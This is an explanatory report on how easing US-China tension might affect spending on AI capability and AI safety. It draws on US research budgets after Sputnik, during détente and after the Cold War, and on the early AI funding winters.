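# How AI investment and safety spending might respond to easing great-power tension

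## What would it mean for AI and safety budgets to follow a rival threat?

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American politicians and executives commonly describe relations between the two countries as a race. Fear of a rival has increased science funding before, most famously when US research spending surged after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. If fear of China increases AI funding in the same way, better relations between Washington and Beijing should reduce that funding, and might also reduce spending on AI safety.

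Easing tension could shrink both AI and safety budgets. It could also shift money from making AI stronger to making it safer, if fear of falling behind is what stops developers from spending more on safety. Or it could change very little, because private companies now pay for most AI, and they consider customers and shareholders as well as competition with China.

### Terms

A thaw is a sustained easing of tension between powers that remain rivals. "Détente" is best kept for the US-Soviet thaw of about 1969 to 1979. Rival powers can cooperate while they compete. In November 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, days after the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*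 (2026). An escalation is a marked rise in tension, from new sanctions and export bans to a military crisis.

Perceived rival threat is how dangerous decision-makers believe a rival to be. Budgets follow this belief, even when it differs from the rival's real strength or intentions.

Capability spending is money and computing power used to make AI systems more powerful or to run more of them. Safety spending is money and computing power used to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes testing, monitoring, oversight and alignment research, which is work on getting systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The two categories overlap. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the cost could reasonably be counted as either.

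The level of safety spending also differs from the safety share, which is safety spending divided by the sum of safety and capability spending. If safety spending grows from 1 to 2 while capability spending grows from 100 to 300, safety spending doubles but its share falls from about 1.0 percent (1/101) to about 0.7 percent (2/302). The share rises only when safety spending grows by a larger percentage than capability spending, or shrinks by a smaller one. A thaw could therefore raise the share while reducing safety spending. If safety spending then fell by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, while capability spending halved to 150, the share would return to about 1.0 percent.

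Whether the level of safety spending or its share of AI spending matters more depends on the work. The level matters more for a general method of detecting deception in AI systems, because inventing one costs about the same however many systems exist. The share is the better guide if every new system needs its own tests and monitoring.

How much an easing of tension would change AI and safety budgets depends on how much of each is rivalry-linked, meaning spending that would be smaller or absent without the perceived threat. A company can cite China when promoting a data centre it would have built anyway, so such statements alone don't show that spending is rivalry-linked.

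### How a threat could reach a budget

A rival threat affects AI spending most directly through defence and research budgets. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Public spending can also lead firms to spend more of their own money. During the Cold War the US government bought computing technology long before a commercial market for it existed, and *Tech-Politik*, a historical study from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces Silicon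 Valley to those defence contracts. But the study also finds that federal money, especially defence money, matters much less to American innovation today. A change in the Pentagon's budget should therefore affect total AI spending less than a similar change affected electronics spending in 1960.

Governments can also make AI cheaper to build through subsidies, faster permits or lighter regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that the national security benefit of moving faster outweighs any risk that oversight could remove. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. Such measures could raise AI investment while reducing safety spending, because they make capability work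 cheaper and remove one reason companies pay for safety work. Abiri disputes that deregulation would raise investment, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets. If so, deregulating to win the race would cut safety spending and do little for capability. However, much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental rules and may not apply to AI.

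Export controls, which are government limits on selling technology to another country, affect the rival's budget. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. Phenomenal World (2025) judged these restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own. He thought that effort was "probably many years behind". A thaw might not end it, because Beijing has little reason to abandon a domestic chip industry when Washington could relax a rule and restore it a year later.

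Investors' and executives' beliefs about a rival can affect where money goes without government action. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay warning that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund, which Transformer puts at over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, has written that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". But such beliefs do not determine spending on their own. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman slowed his company's development the same month and wrote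 that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

The last channel is political. Rivalry affects how feasible it is to adopt safety rules and to work jointly with the other side. On 21 May 2026 Trump called off an order on vetting the most powerful AI models, hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Lobbying also influenced him. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had played a key role in lobbying against the order.

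Less than two weeks later, the administration issued an order after all, asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The threat from China had not noticeably eased in the meantime, so rivalry seems to have limited the scope for safety rules without eliminating it.

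Easing tension would not necessarily bring much joint work on AI safety. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Within a week, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is hard because both have also declared AI valuable for global competition.

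### Who gains from alarm

People who want money can make a rival seem more threatening. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. According to Transformer, one of those officials came to think that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Palantir and Scale AI, two suppliers to the Pentagon, pressed it to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts in the same period. Companies and investors also invoke the threat to resist regulation. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests on powerful models, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Industry witnesses at the US Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024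 also frequently invoked hostility between countries, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

Perceived threats from rivals shaped American policy before AI was an issue. In the 1950s, inflated estimates of Soviet forces led American officials to make policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. President Dwight Eisenhower thought that scientists and education advocates were using Sputnik to get more government money. "One had only to say 'moon' or 'missile' and everyone went berserk," he complained. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks), a review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy papers, cites research that finds the Chinese central government also presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

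Motives are hard to prove, and people can believe a warning they profit from. Commercial interests also differ. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips abroad, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Transformer has its own tie to disclose, because its main funder also backed two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. A threat that people exaggerate today may also become real. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humans, and they warn the United States against provoking such a race.

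All this makes the link between threat and spending hard to interpret. If an agency wants a bigger budget, warns of a threat and gets the money, threat and spending rise together, but the wish for money came first. During a thaw, the same agency has strong reason to keep warning of the threat or to find another argument for its budget, so talk of a threat can outlast the tension that prompted it.

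### What would count as evidence

A simple equation sets out what an investigator would want to know:

percentage change in spending = (a × rise in threat) − (b × fall in threat) + other causes

Here a is how strongly spending responds when the perceived threat grows, and b is how strongly it responds when the threat recedes. Capability spending and safety spending each have their own a and b. Safety's share of spending falls in an escalation if capability has the larger a, and rises in a thaw if capability has the larger b. Both numbers are hard to measure because perceived threat has no natural unit.

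For budgets to follow a rival threat, spending must change after the threat does, and the threat can be hard to date. Sputnik was launched in October 1957. By then the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, had already received its first substantial budget, because Congress had read the foundation's 1955 study of Soviet scientific manpower. Dating the threat from Sputnik would therefore credit the satellite with growth that was already under way. That earlier growth also followed a perceived threat, raised by the study, so the relevant date is when decision-makers changed their minds. It also helps to count what agencies actually spent, since the Pentagon figures for 2021 and 2024 are requests, and Congress can grant more or less.

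An investigator must then rule out other causes. In 1957 Eisenhower faced a recession and political opponents eager to blame his thrift for a Soviet success. The Pentagon's AI requests grew over a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave every large organisation a reason to buy AI whether or not it was worried about China. Safety efforts have other causes too. The push to vet powerful models in May 2026 followed growing concern about how well AI could find flaws in software, and the model that most alarmed the US Treasury was American, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If research budgets unrelated to the rival grow just as fast, the threat probably explains little of the growth.

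Falls in threat need to be tested separately, because spending may respond much less to a fall (b) than to a rise (a). A scare creates agencies, contracts and jobs, and the people who depend on them will defend them after it passes. A half-built data centre is also worth more finished than abandoned. Most of the familiar stories about rivalry and research money involve a growing threat, so they are evidence about a, whereas the effect of a thaw depends on b.

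### US-Soviet tension from 1957 to 1991

Tension rose and fell several times during the Cold War, which makes it possible to test whether budgets followed. After Sputnik, tension stayed high through the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two powers came close to nuclear war. It eased in 1963, when Washington and Moscow set up an emergency hotline and signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although the Vietnam War soon set them against each other again. Détente began around 1969 with talks on limiting nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements in May 1972, and an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in July 1975. Relations worsened in the later 1970s, and détente ended when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Tension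 peaked again in 1983, when Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme in March and a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, signed a treaty with Reagan in December 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range land-based missiles, and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

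## Did research budgets rise after Sputnik and fall with détente?

US government spending on research and development (R&D) rose steeply after Sputnik and later fell, but the fall began before détente. As a share of the economy, federal R&D peaked in 1964, five years before the United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on limiting nuclear weapons. Most of the money the government added after 1957, and most of what it later cut, paid for development, which turns knowledge into working products such as missiles and spacecraft, rather than for research.

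### The response to Sputnik

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, a harmless 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Americans worried more about the rocket that had lifted it, which might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The danger was less immediate than it looked, because Soviet guidance systems lagged behind American ones and Soviet engineers could not yet make a warhead small enough for the rocket's nose cone, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a book about Eisenhower's presidency.

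Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, had assured him that the army could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier with its Redstone rocket. The administration had given the job to a separate navy project so that satellite work would not disrupt missile work and scientists everywhere could share the data. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, advised Eisenhower that the country could not "constantly change our program with every action by the Russians".

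Few other influential people were so calm. Senator Stuart Symington blamed the president's thrift for a Soviet lead in missiles and demanded an investigation. Wernher von Braun, who ran the army's missile agency, promised the incoming defence secretary a satellite in sixty days. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, told fellow Democrats in January 1958 that the winners of the race into space would have "total control over the earth".

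Many historians describe a public panic after Sputnik, but Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans never panicked. In his account, politicians and journalists created the crisis, some out of sincere concern and others because they saw that the president was vulnerable. Scientists and the defence industry also saw a chance to get more government money. If he is right, a perceived threat can raise a budget without frightening most voters, as long as it frightens or benefits the people who influence the budget.

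In November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. Eisenhower responded by appointing a science adviser, James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and by putting one official in charge of all missile development. The government also founded two agencies within months of Sputnik. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) was meant to fund advanced military research and guard against technological surprise. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) took over an existing aeronautics agency and some of the Pentagon's space work.

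The National Defense Education Act followed in September 1958, with federal loans for students and fellowships for graduate study. *The Cold War, Technology and the American University* (Douglass, 1999) recounts that members of Congress had proposed some fifty bills for student loans or scholarships in 1956 alone, and that all of them failed because lawmakers thought education was a matter for the states. Sputnik gave advocates the votes they had lacked. Existing plans and resources help explain why the response was so quick. Von Braun already had a rocket, the universities had a list of requests, and the aeronautics agency had laboratories and staff.

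Eisenhower raised defence spending above what he thought necessary but kept it below what his critics wanted. The increase was therefore a compromise between people who saw very different threats.

### How much the budgets grew

US federal agencies increased their R&D commitments by 92 percent in the two years before Sputnik, from $2.0 billion in fiscal year 1955 to $3.9 billion in fiscal year 1957, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D*. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal year 1957 ended three months before the launch. By fiscal year 1959, commitments had risen a further 70 percent, to $6.7 billion. Prices were rising by only a few percent a year, so inflation accounts for little of either increase.

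The growth rate was therefore higher before Sputnik than after it, although the later increase was larger in dollars. Sputnik still seems to have made a difference. Spending rose by 16 percent in fiscal year 1958, which was already under way at the time of the launch, and by 46 percent in 1959, the first year whose budget the administration drew up after the launch. But the earlier growth also had a Soviet cause. The first Soviet atomic bomb test, in 1949, ended the American monopoly and led to larger research programmes in the army, the air force and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the National Academies' *The Evolution and Impact of Federal Government Support for R&D*. The rise in spending over the 1950s looks more like a response to the long rivalry with the Soviet Union than to Sputnik alone.

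Development received 85 percent of the money the government added between fiscal years 1957 and 1959. Basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind, grew by 78 percent but was still only 7 percent of the total. Counting new university laboratories would therefore miss most of the increase.

Growth continued into the 1960s, often at more than 10 percent a year after inflation. Federally funded R&D was 0.82 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1955, according to the statistics centre's *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D*. It reached 1.86 percent in 1964, according to José Luis Ricón's *US Federal R&D spending decline*, an essay on his research blog, Nintil. R&D's share of federal outlays also rose, from 2.4 percent in 1949, according to the budget table *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, to 12.3 percent in 1965, according to *Government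 Competition with Industry* (1978), published by the aerospace industry's trade association, AIA.

Official figures also divide all American R&D spending, public and private, by who paid for it and for what purpose. The table gives each group's percentage of the total.

| Year | Federal: defence | Federal: space | Federal: other civilian | Companies and other non-federal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
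| 1957 | 53.2 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 37.1 |
| 1961 | 50.4 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 34.9 |
| 1965 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 11.1 | 34.9 |
| 1969 | 34.7 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 41.4 |
| 1972 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 14.9 | 44.2 |

The big increase in space spending came after 1961, following a second Soviet success. Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961, and six weeks later President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon. Project Apollo, which achieved that goal, was mainly a development programme. Its engineers had to design and build new rockets, spacecraft and launch sites.

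Rivalry does not explain all the growth in civilian research. Federal spending on medical research accelerated in the late 1950s because its supporters chaired the right congressional committees, citizens lobbied for research on particular diseases, and the National Institutes of Health had a persuasive director. The National Academies history describes the growth in medical research as "nearly unabated" up to the mid-1990s, through every rise and fall in tension with Moscow. Medical research is the closest thing to a comparison group in the federal budget, and its growth suggests that some of the increase after 1957 would have come without Sputnik.

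### Why the fall came before détente

From 1966 to 1975, federal support for non-defence R&D fell by nearly 22 percent after inflation. The National Academies call this the only substantial reduction in federal R&D in the five decades after the Second World War. They do not mention détente, and attribute the reduction to the cost of the Vietnam War, the completion of Apollo, and doubts about advanced technology that the war and the environmental movement had encouraged.

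Apollo's schedule fits the timing of the decline best. NASA did most of its building in the mid-1960s, before the first crew flew in 1968, and a rocket costs much more to develop than to launch again. Space fell from 21 percent of American R&D spending in 1965 to 11.5 percent in 1969, so nearly three-quarters of the drop in its share between 1965 and 1972 came before détente began. NASA's administrators, James Webb and Thomas Paine, tried to keep up the momentum of the Apollo years, according to *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), but the Vietnam War and domestic programmes competed for the same money.

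The breakdown of the decline also counts against détente as its cause. Between 1965 and 1972, the federal government's share of American R&D fell by about nine percentage points. Space research fell by thirteen points, other civilian research rose by almost four, and defence research barely changed. If a weaker Soviet threat had driven the cuts, defence research should have shrunk at least as much as the rest.

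The thaw of 1963 is a better candidate for the cause of the decline, since it came a year before federal R&D peaked as a share of GDP. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together, which weakened the argument for racing there. Defence's share of American R&D fell from 49 percent in 1962 to 33 percent in 1965. But the air force and navy had already brought their first Minuteman and Polaris missiles into service, so some of the most expensive development work was ending anyway. Space, the programme most openly justified by rivalry, kept growing, from 14 percent of R&D in 1963 to 21 percent in 1965, though contracts NASA had already signed would have produced some of that growth even if enthusiasm had faded. The thaw may have contributed to the decline, but it is hard to show that it did more.

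Great-power rivalry can also reduce research spending. The United States fought the Vietnam War to contain communism, and the war took money away from research. When a rivalry escalates into fighting, governments can end up spending on soldiers and ammunition at the expense of research that would take ten years to produce results.

Inflation then made cuts easier. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1969 and 1979, so an agency whose budget stayed flat in dollars lost about half of its purchasing power without anyone voting for a reduction. R&D's share of the federal budget also fell, from 12.3 percent in 1965 to 5.7 percent in 1978 by the AIA's count. That drop exaggerates the loss to research, because the rest of the budget was growing fast, partly due to Medicare and Medicaid, the health insurance programmes Congress created in 1965. The AIA also had an interest in making the decline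 look severe, since its members earned part of their income from federal contracts.

Federal spending on research, as distinct from development, held up much better. The table excludes development and uses figures from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), in billions of constant 1996 dollars. Applied research, unlike basic research, has a practical aim.

| Year | Federal basic research | Change over ten years | Federal applied research | Change over ten years |
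|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.6 | | 7.8 | |
| 1970 | 8.6 | +141% | 10.7 | +37% |
| 1980 | 10.9 | +27% | 11.0 | +3% |
| 1990 | 16.3 | +49% | 15.9 | +45% |
| 2000 | 21.8 | +34% | 13.5 | −15% |

Growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, the decade of détente, but neither kind of research was smaller in 1980 than in 1970. Ricón notes that federal R&D fell by about two-thirds as a share of GDP between 1964 and 2021, but that without space and defence the fall from peak to bottom was less than half.

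Comparing total research budgets ten years apart can miss a deep dip in between or a crisis in one field, and US physics had both. Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) describes "extraordinary cuts" by the Nixon administration around 1970 and a 15-year slump in American physics, worse than the one during the Great Depression. Young scientists left the field in large numbers. The cuts coincided with the start of détente, but Blum (2026), in *Scientists weathering Trump’s attacks on research can look to the past*, writes that Nixon cut research widely while also shifting funds to projects he favoured. During the 1970s the government also spent more on energy and environmental research, after an oil crisis and a rise in environmental concern.

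Scientists who did not yet have a place on a mission team suffered most. NASA still developed and launched major missions in the 1970s, including the two Voyager probes to the outer planets. Scientists surveyed in *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* recalled that joining an established mission team was an important way to get money. One who earned a doctorate in 1973 explained that people contributed to "blanket proposals" for a whole group instead of applying for their own funds. Others struggled to find any support.

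### The Pentagon's retreat from the universities

Defence research as a whole kept its share of American R&D after 1965, but the Pentagon's support for universities collapsed. That support had begun long before Sputnik. In *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts* (1982), Killian, Eisenhower's former science adviser, traced it to the Second World War, when universities had developed radar and the atomic bomb. He wrote that the Office of Naval Research and other military agencies funded basic science on campus generously, with few restrictions and little secrecy, out of gratitude for that work and to rebuild graduate training.

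Some of this research had no obvious military use. The navy helped pay for Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, which tested theories of gravity. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) reports that the military did not try to direct the group's research. One scientist recalled that "the military was in the business of training scientists."

Congress began to question such projects in the mid-1960s, according to *En busca de los efectos gravitacionales de Birkhoff* (2019), a history of another gravity project that the US Army funded. That project had lost its funding and closed in 1964. In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of Public Law 91-121. It barred the Defense Department from paying for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function".

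The amendment followed years of protest against the Vietnam War and against military money on campus. It was meant to move universities onto civilian funding, according to *William A. Bardeen* (2026), a biography of the physicist. Many research groups lost their military contracts and turned to the National Science Foundation and the Atomic Energy Commission, which could not replace the money at once, and university posts became scarce. Dicke's group last credited the Office of Naval Research in a 1972 paper. Congress relaxed the wording in 1970 so that research needed only a potential military use to qualify, but the Pentagon did not restore its old level of support.

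*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines what happened after the Pentagon cut its funding for American university research. Between 1945 and 1970 the Pentagon was one of the largest funders of that research, and the most important in the physical sciences and engineering. By the mid-1970s its funding had fallen by nearly two-thirds, and it never fully recovered. The economists compared early-career scientists whom the Pentagon was funding in 1970 with their peers, and tracked patents in the areas of technology that depended most on Pentagon-funded science.

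Scientists with Pentagon funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities. Many went into industry, which turned their knowledge into products, and some became more likely to patent. Even so, the cuts seem to have reduced science-based innovation in the related technologies overall, and America's lead narrowed in fields that the Pentagon had once driven. The number of university scientists, the number of new doctorates and the amount of published research also fell.

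The cuts also hurt the military. Fewer people with doctorates went to work in the defence industry. In the areas most exposed to the cuts, the number of defence patents that drew on science rose at first but fell in the long run. This makes sense if companies first used the knowledge and people that universities had already produced, and later found that universities were producing less of both. Anyone who judged the cuts after five years would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

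Scientists who took Pentagon money in 1970 may have been closer to industry from the start, so some of them would probably have moved anyway. The broader declines are harder to explain that way. The comparisons measure the effects of losing money but can't show why it was lost. Gross and colleagues attribute the loss to "political pressures".

Détente could have added to those pressures, since a country that fears its rival less may be more willing to restrict its military, but the dates make it doubtful that détente was the main cause. Congress wrote and debated the Mansfield Amendment while half a million American troops were in Vietnam, before arms talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Nixon signed the law containing the amendment two days later. The amendment also restricted research that was remote from weapons and left missile and aircraft development alone. If lawmakers had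 concluded that the Soviet Union was no longer dangerous, one would expect the reverse.

The pressure on AI research also had other causes. For federal science in general, the Mansfield episode is evidence that a government can quickly withdraw research money during a thaw for reasons largely unrelated to it.

### Defence research after 1979

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and Reagan's election a year later brought another surge in research spending. Defence R&D grew by well over half in real terms between 1980 and 1987. Federal applied research rose by 45 percent over the 1980s, after growing by only 3 percent in the 1970s, and basic research grew almost twice as fast as before. This is the best evidence in the series that renewed tension raised research spending, because spending clearly changed direction soon after relations worsened.

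The Pentagon also renewed its ties with universities. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, written by activists who opposed the move, credits George Gamota, the Pentagon's director for research, with leading the effort. The activists saw other motives besides fear of the Soviet Union. Federal research support had been falling in real terms, so scientists needed the money, and Pentagon officials worried that they had lost influence over long-term research.

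The new money had more specific aims than the old. Under the University Research Initiative of the 1980s, the Pentagon awarded the engineer Frank Marble of the California Institute of Technology $1.75 million over three years to study how fuel behaves in a hypersonic plane. He was about to receive the second instalment, Kris Herbst reported in *The Scientist*, when the department moved money from California and Massachusetts to states with less research. The move reflected competition among legislators over where to spend university research money, rather than a decision to spend less of it.

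Defence R&D peaked around 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell, so the decline began before the end of the Cold War, the clearest case of a rival disappearing. The federal deficit was part of the reason. A 1985 law limited borrowing, and research programmes then had to compete more directly with everything else in the budget. But by 1987 Gorbachev had been in power for two years and the perceived threat was also falling, so the two causes are hard to separate.

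Over the decade after 1987, defence R&D fell by roughly a quarter in real terms, while purchases of weapons fell by more than half. The Pentagon protected research better than production, perhaps because a government unsure about future enemies can keep its options open by continuing to design weapons without buying them. Federal funding for applied research fell by 15 percent between 1990 and 2000, while funding for basic research rose by 34 percent.

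Budget rules in Washington cannot fully explain this decline, because defence R&D fell relative to GDP around the world in the 1990s, according to the National Science Foundation's Division of Science Resources Studies. Countries with very different deficits were cutting at the same time, and the end of the Cold War is the obvious thing they had in common. This makes the 1990s better evidence than the 1970s that research budgets fall when a threat recedes.

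Officials also found new reasons to fund research. During the 1980s, competition from Asian manufacturers had become an argument for helping American companies with their research. In 1993 ARPA, which the government had founded after Sputnik, began leading the Technology Reinvestment Program to support industrial competitiveness. Through the program, six federal departments and agencies paid for technologies with both military and commercial uses. Even so, in 1995 Congress took back nearly $2 billion of R&D money that it had already approved for that year, and larger cuts were due in 1996.

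By 1999 industry was paying for 68.5 percent of American R&D. The government's share had fallen partly because industry's spending had grown so quickly. In real terms, company spending on applied research rose by 56 percent in the 1990s, while federal spending on it fell. The federal government funded almost two-thirds of the country's R&D when Sputnik was launched and now funds less than a fifth, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026).

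### Were the rises and falls symmetrical?

Federal R&D spending rose and then fell all the way back as a share of GDP, but most of the increase in real dollars lasted. Federally funded R&D was 0.71 percent of GDP in 1953 and, after surges in the 1960s and 1980s, 0.66 percent in 2000, according to an earlier edition of *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D*. Because the economy had grown so much, the federal government still spent more than four times as much on R&D in real dollars in 2000 as in 1953. Real dollars are the better measure of how many researchers the government can employ.

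Federal R&D also rose much faster than it fell. It climbed from 0.82 to 1.86 percent of GDP in nine years, then took about thirty to come back down, with a partial recovery in the 1980s. Total federal R&D grew by 70 percent in the two years after Sputnik. The largest cuts in real dollars were slower. Non-defence R&D lost 22 percent over nine years, and defence R&D lost about a quarter over ten. In the earlier equation, b (the response to a falling threat) was smaller than a (the response to a rising one) for federal research as a whole. It is impossible to say with any confidence how much smaller, because Apollo, Vietnam, inflation and deficits were changing the same budgets.

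Pentagon-funded university research was a clear exception. It lost nearly two-thirds of its money within a few years, and the 1980s surge did not fully restore it, probably because it had weaker political support. NASA and the weapons makers had large workforces spread across many states, while the students and faculty at the universities included some of the loudest opponents of military funding. Public money for long-term AI research could be vulnerable to similar cuts if it has few organised supporters, however relations between the US and China change.

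Some effects of the surge outlasted the threat. NASA and DARPA still operate almost seventy years after Sputnik. Defence's share of federal R&D fell from about 85 percent in the late 1950s to about 49 percent now, but War on the Rocks attributes this mainly to growth in civilian research, especially medicine, rather than to a retreat by the Pentagon.

A strong rival does not guarantee a rising budget either. Federal R&D funding fell by 5.4 percent in fiscal year 2025, and its defence component by 8.5 percent, according to the statistics centre's *Federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*. During that year, American tariffs on most Chinese goods briefly passed 100 percent. *Reverse Sputnik* (Burrows, 2026) contrasts these cuts with the response of 1957 and notes that the Trump administration was making them while talking about competition with China. For 2026, the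 administration proposed cutting non-defence R&D by a further 21 percent, but Congress settled on a cut of about 5 percent.

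## Did easing tension cause the AI winters?

AI winters are the lean years that followed several sharp cuts to AI research funding. Easing tension between the great powers is a poor explanation for most of these cuts. Funders usually made them because AI had not done what researchers promised, or because money was short for reasons that had little to do with the Soviet Union. Tension may still have affected how long funders were willing to wait for results.

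The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, when researchers who remembered the cuts of the 1970s warned a conference that enthusiasm for AI exceeded what the technology could do. They took the name from "nuclear winter" and predicted that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders. US-Soviet relations were very bad at the time and AI budgets were growing, but the researchers were warning about disappointment with AI, not about diplomacy.

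### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Few AI projects have depended on a rival as clearly as early machine translation did. From 1954 the US government funded it generously because officials wanted to read Russian documents and scientific reports quickly. The Central Intelligence Agency was a keen supporter. Also in 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a machine that translated Russian into English, which newspapers covered prominently. The machine had a vocabulary of 250 words and translated 49 sentences that its makers had picked.

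Progress then stalled because many words have several meanings, and a program can't choose between them without some idea of what the sentence is about. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to find out why the work was going so slowly. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government, which had spent about $20 million by then, ended its support.

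The academy appointed the committee a year after the hotline agreement and the test-ban treaty, which is some evidence that easing tension played a part. But by 1966 the United States was at war in Vietnam with an enemy that Moscow supplied, and its intelligence agencies still had plenty of Russian to read. The committee compared machines with human translators, and the machines would have done worse in a crisis too. A more frightened government might still have kept paying for the research to guard against a Soviet breakthrough.

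### The Lighthill report

In 1973 James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, surveyed the field for the Science Research Council, which funded British university science. He concluded that AI had failed to achieve its "grandiose objectives" and that its few successes owed more to older disciplines than to AI.

His main technical objection was combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten options at each step must consider 100 possibilities after two steps and ten billion after ten, so a method that works well on a toy problem can be useless on a real one. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied that researchers had known about this all along. Even so, support for the field collapsed in Britain, and AI research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex.

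Little about this cut suggests that détente caused it, apart from its timing, a year after Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first arms agreements. The funder was a civilian research council, and Lighthill's complaints were about what the programs could do. Britain's own relations with Moscow were also poor, because it had expelled 105 Soviet officials for spying in 1971.

### DARPA loses patience

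From 1962 most American AI research depended on one office at DARPA, the Information Processing Techniques Office. Its first directors gave large sums to a few laboratories and mostly let the researchers decide how to spend them. Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

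The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 tied Pentagon research to military functions, and its first effect on these laboratories was paperwork. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the office at the time, recalled that it had to fund more development alongside its research so that it could defend the mix. When the office described AI to Congress, it now stressed the possible impact of the work and played down the theory. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, that the Pentagon kept its new policies after Congress softened the rule. The Pentagon also transferred several basic computer science programmes to the National Science Foundation.

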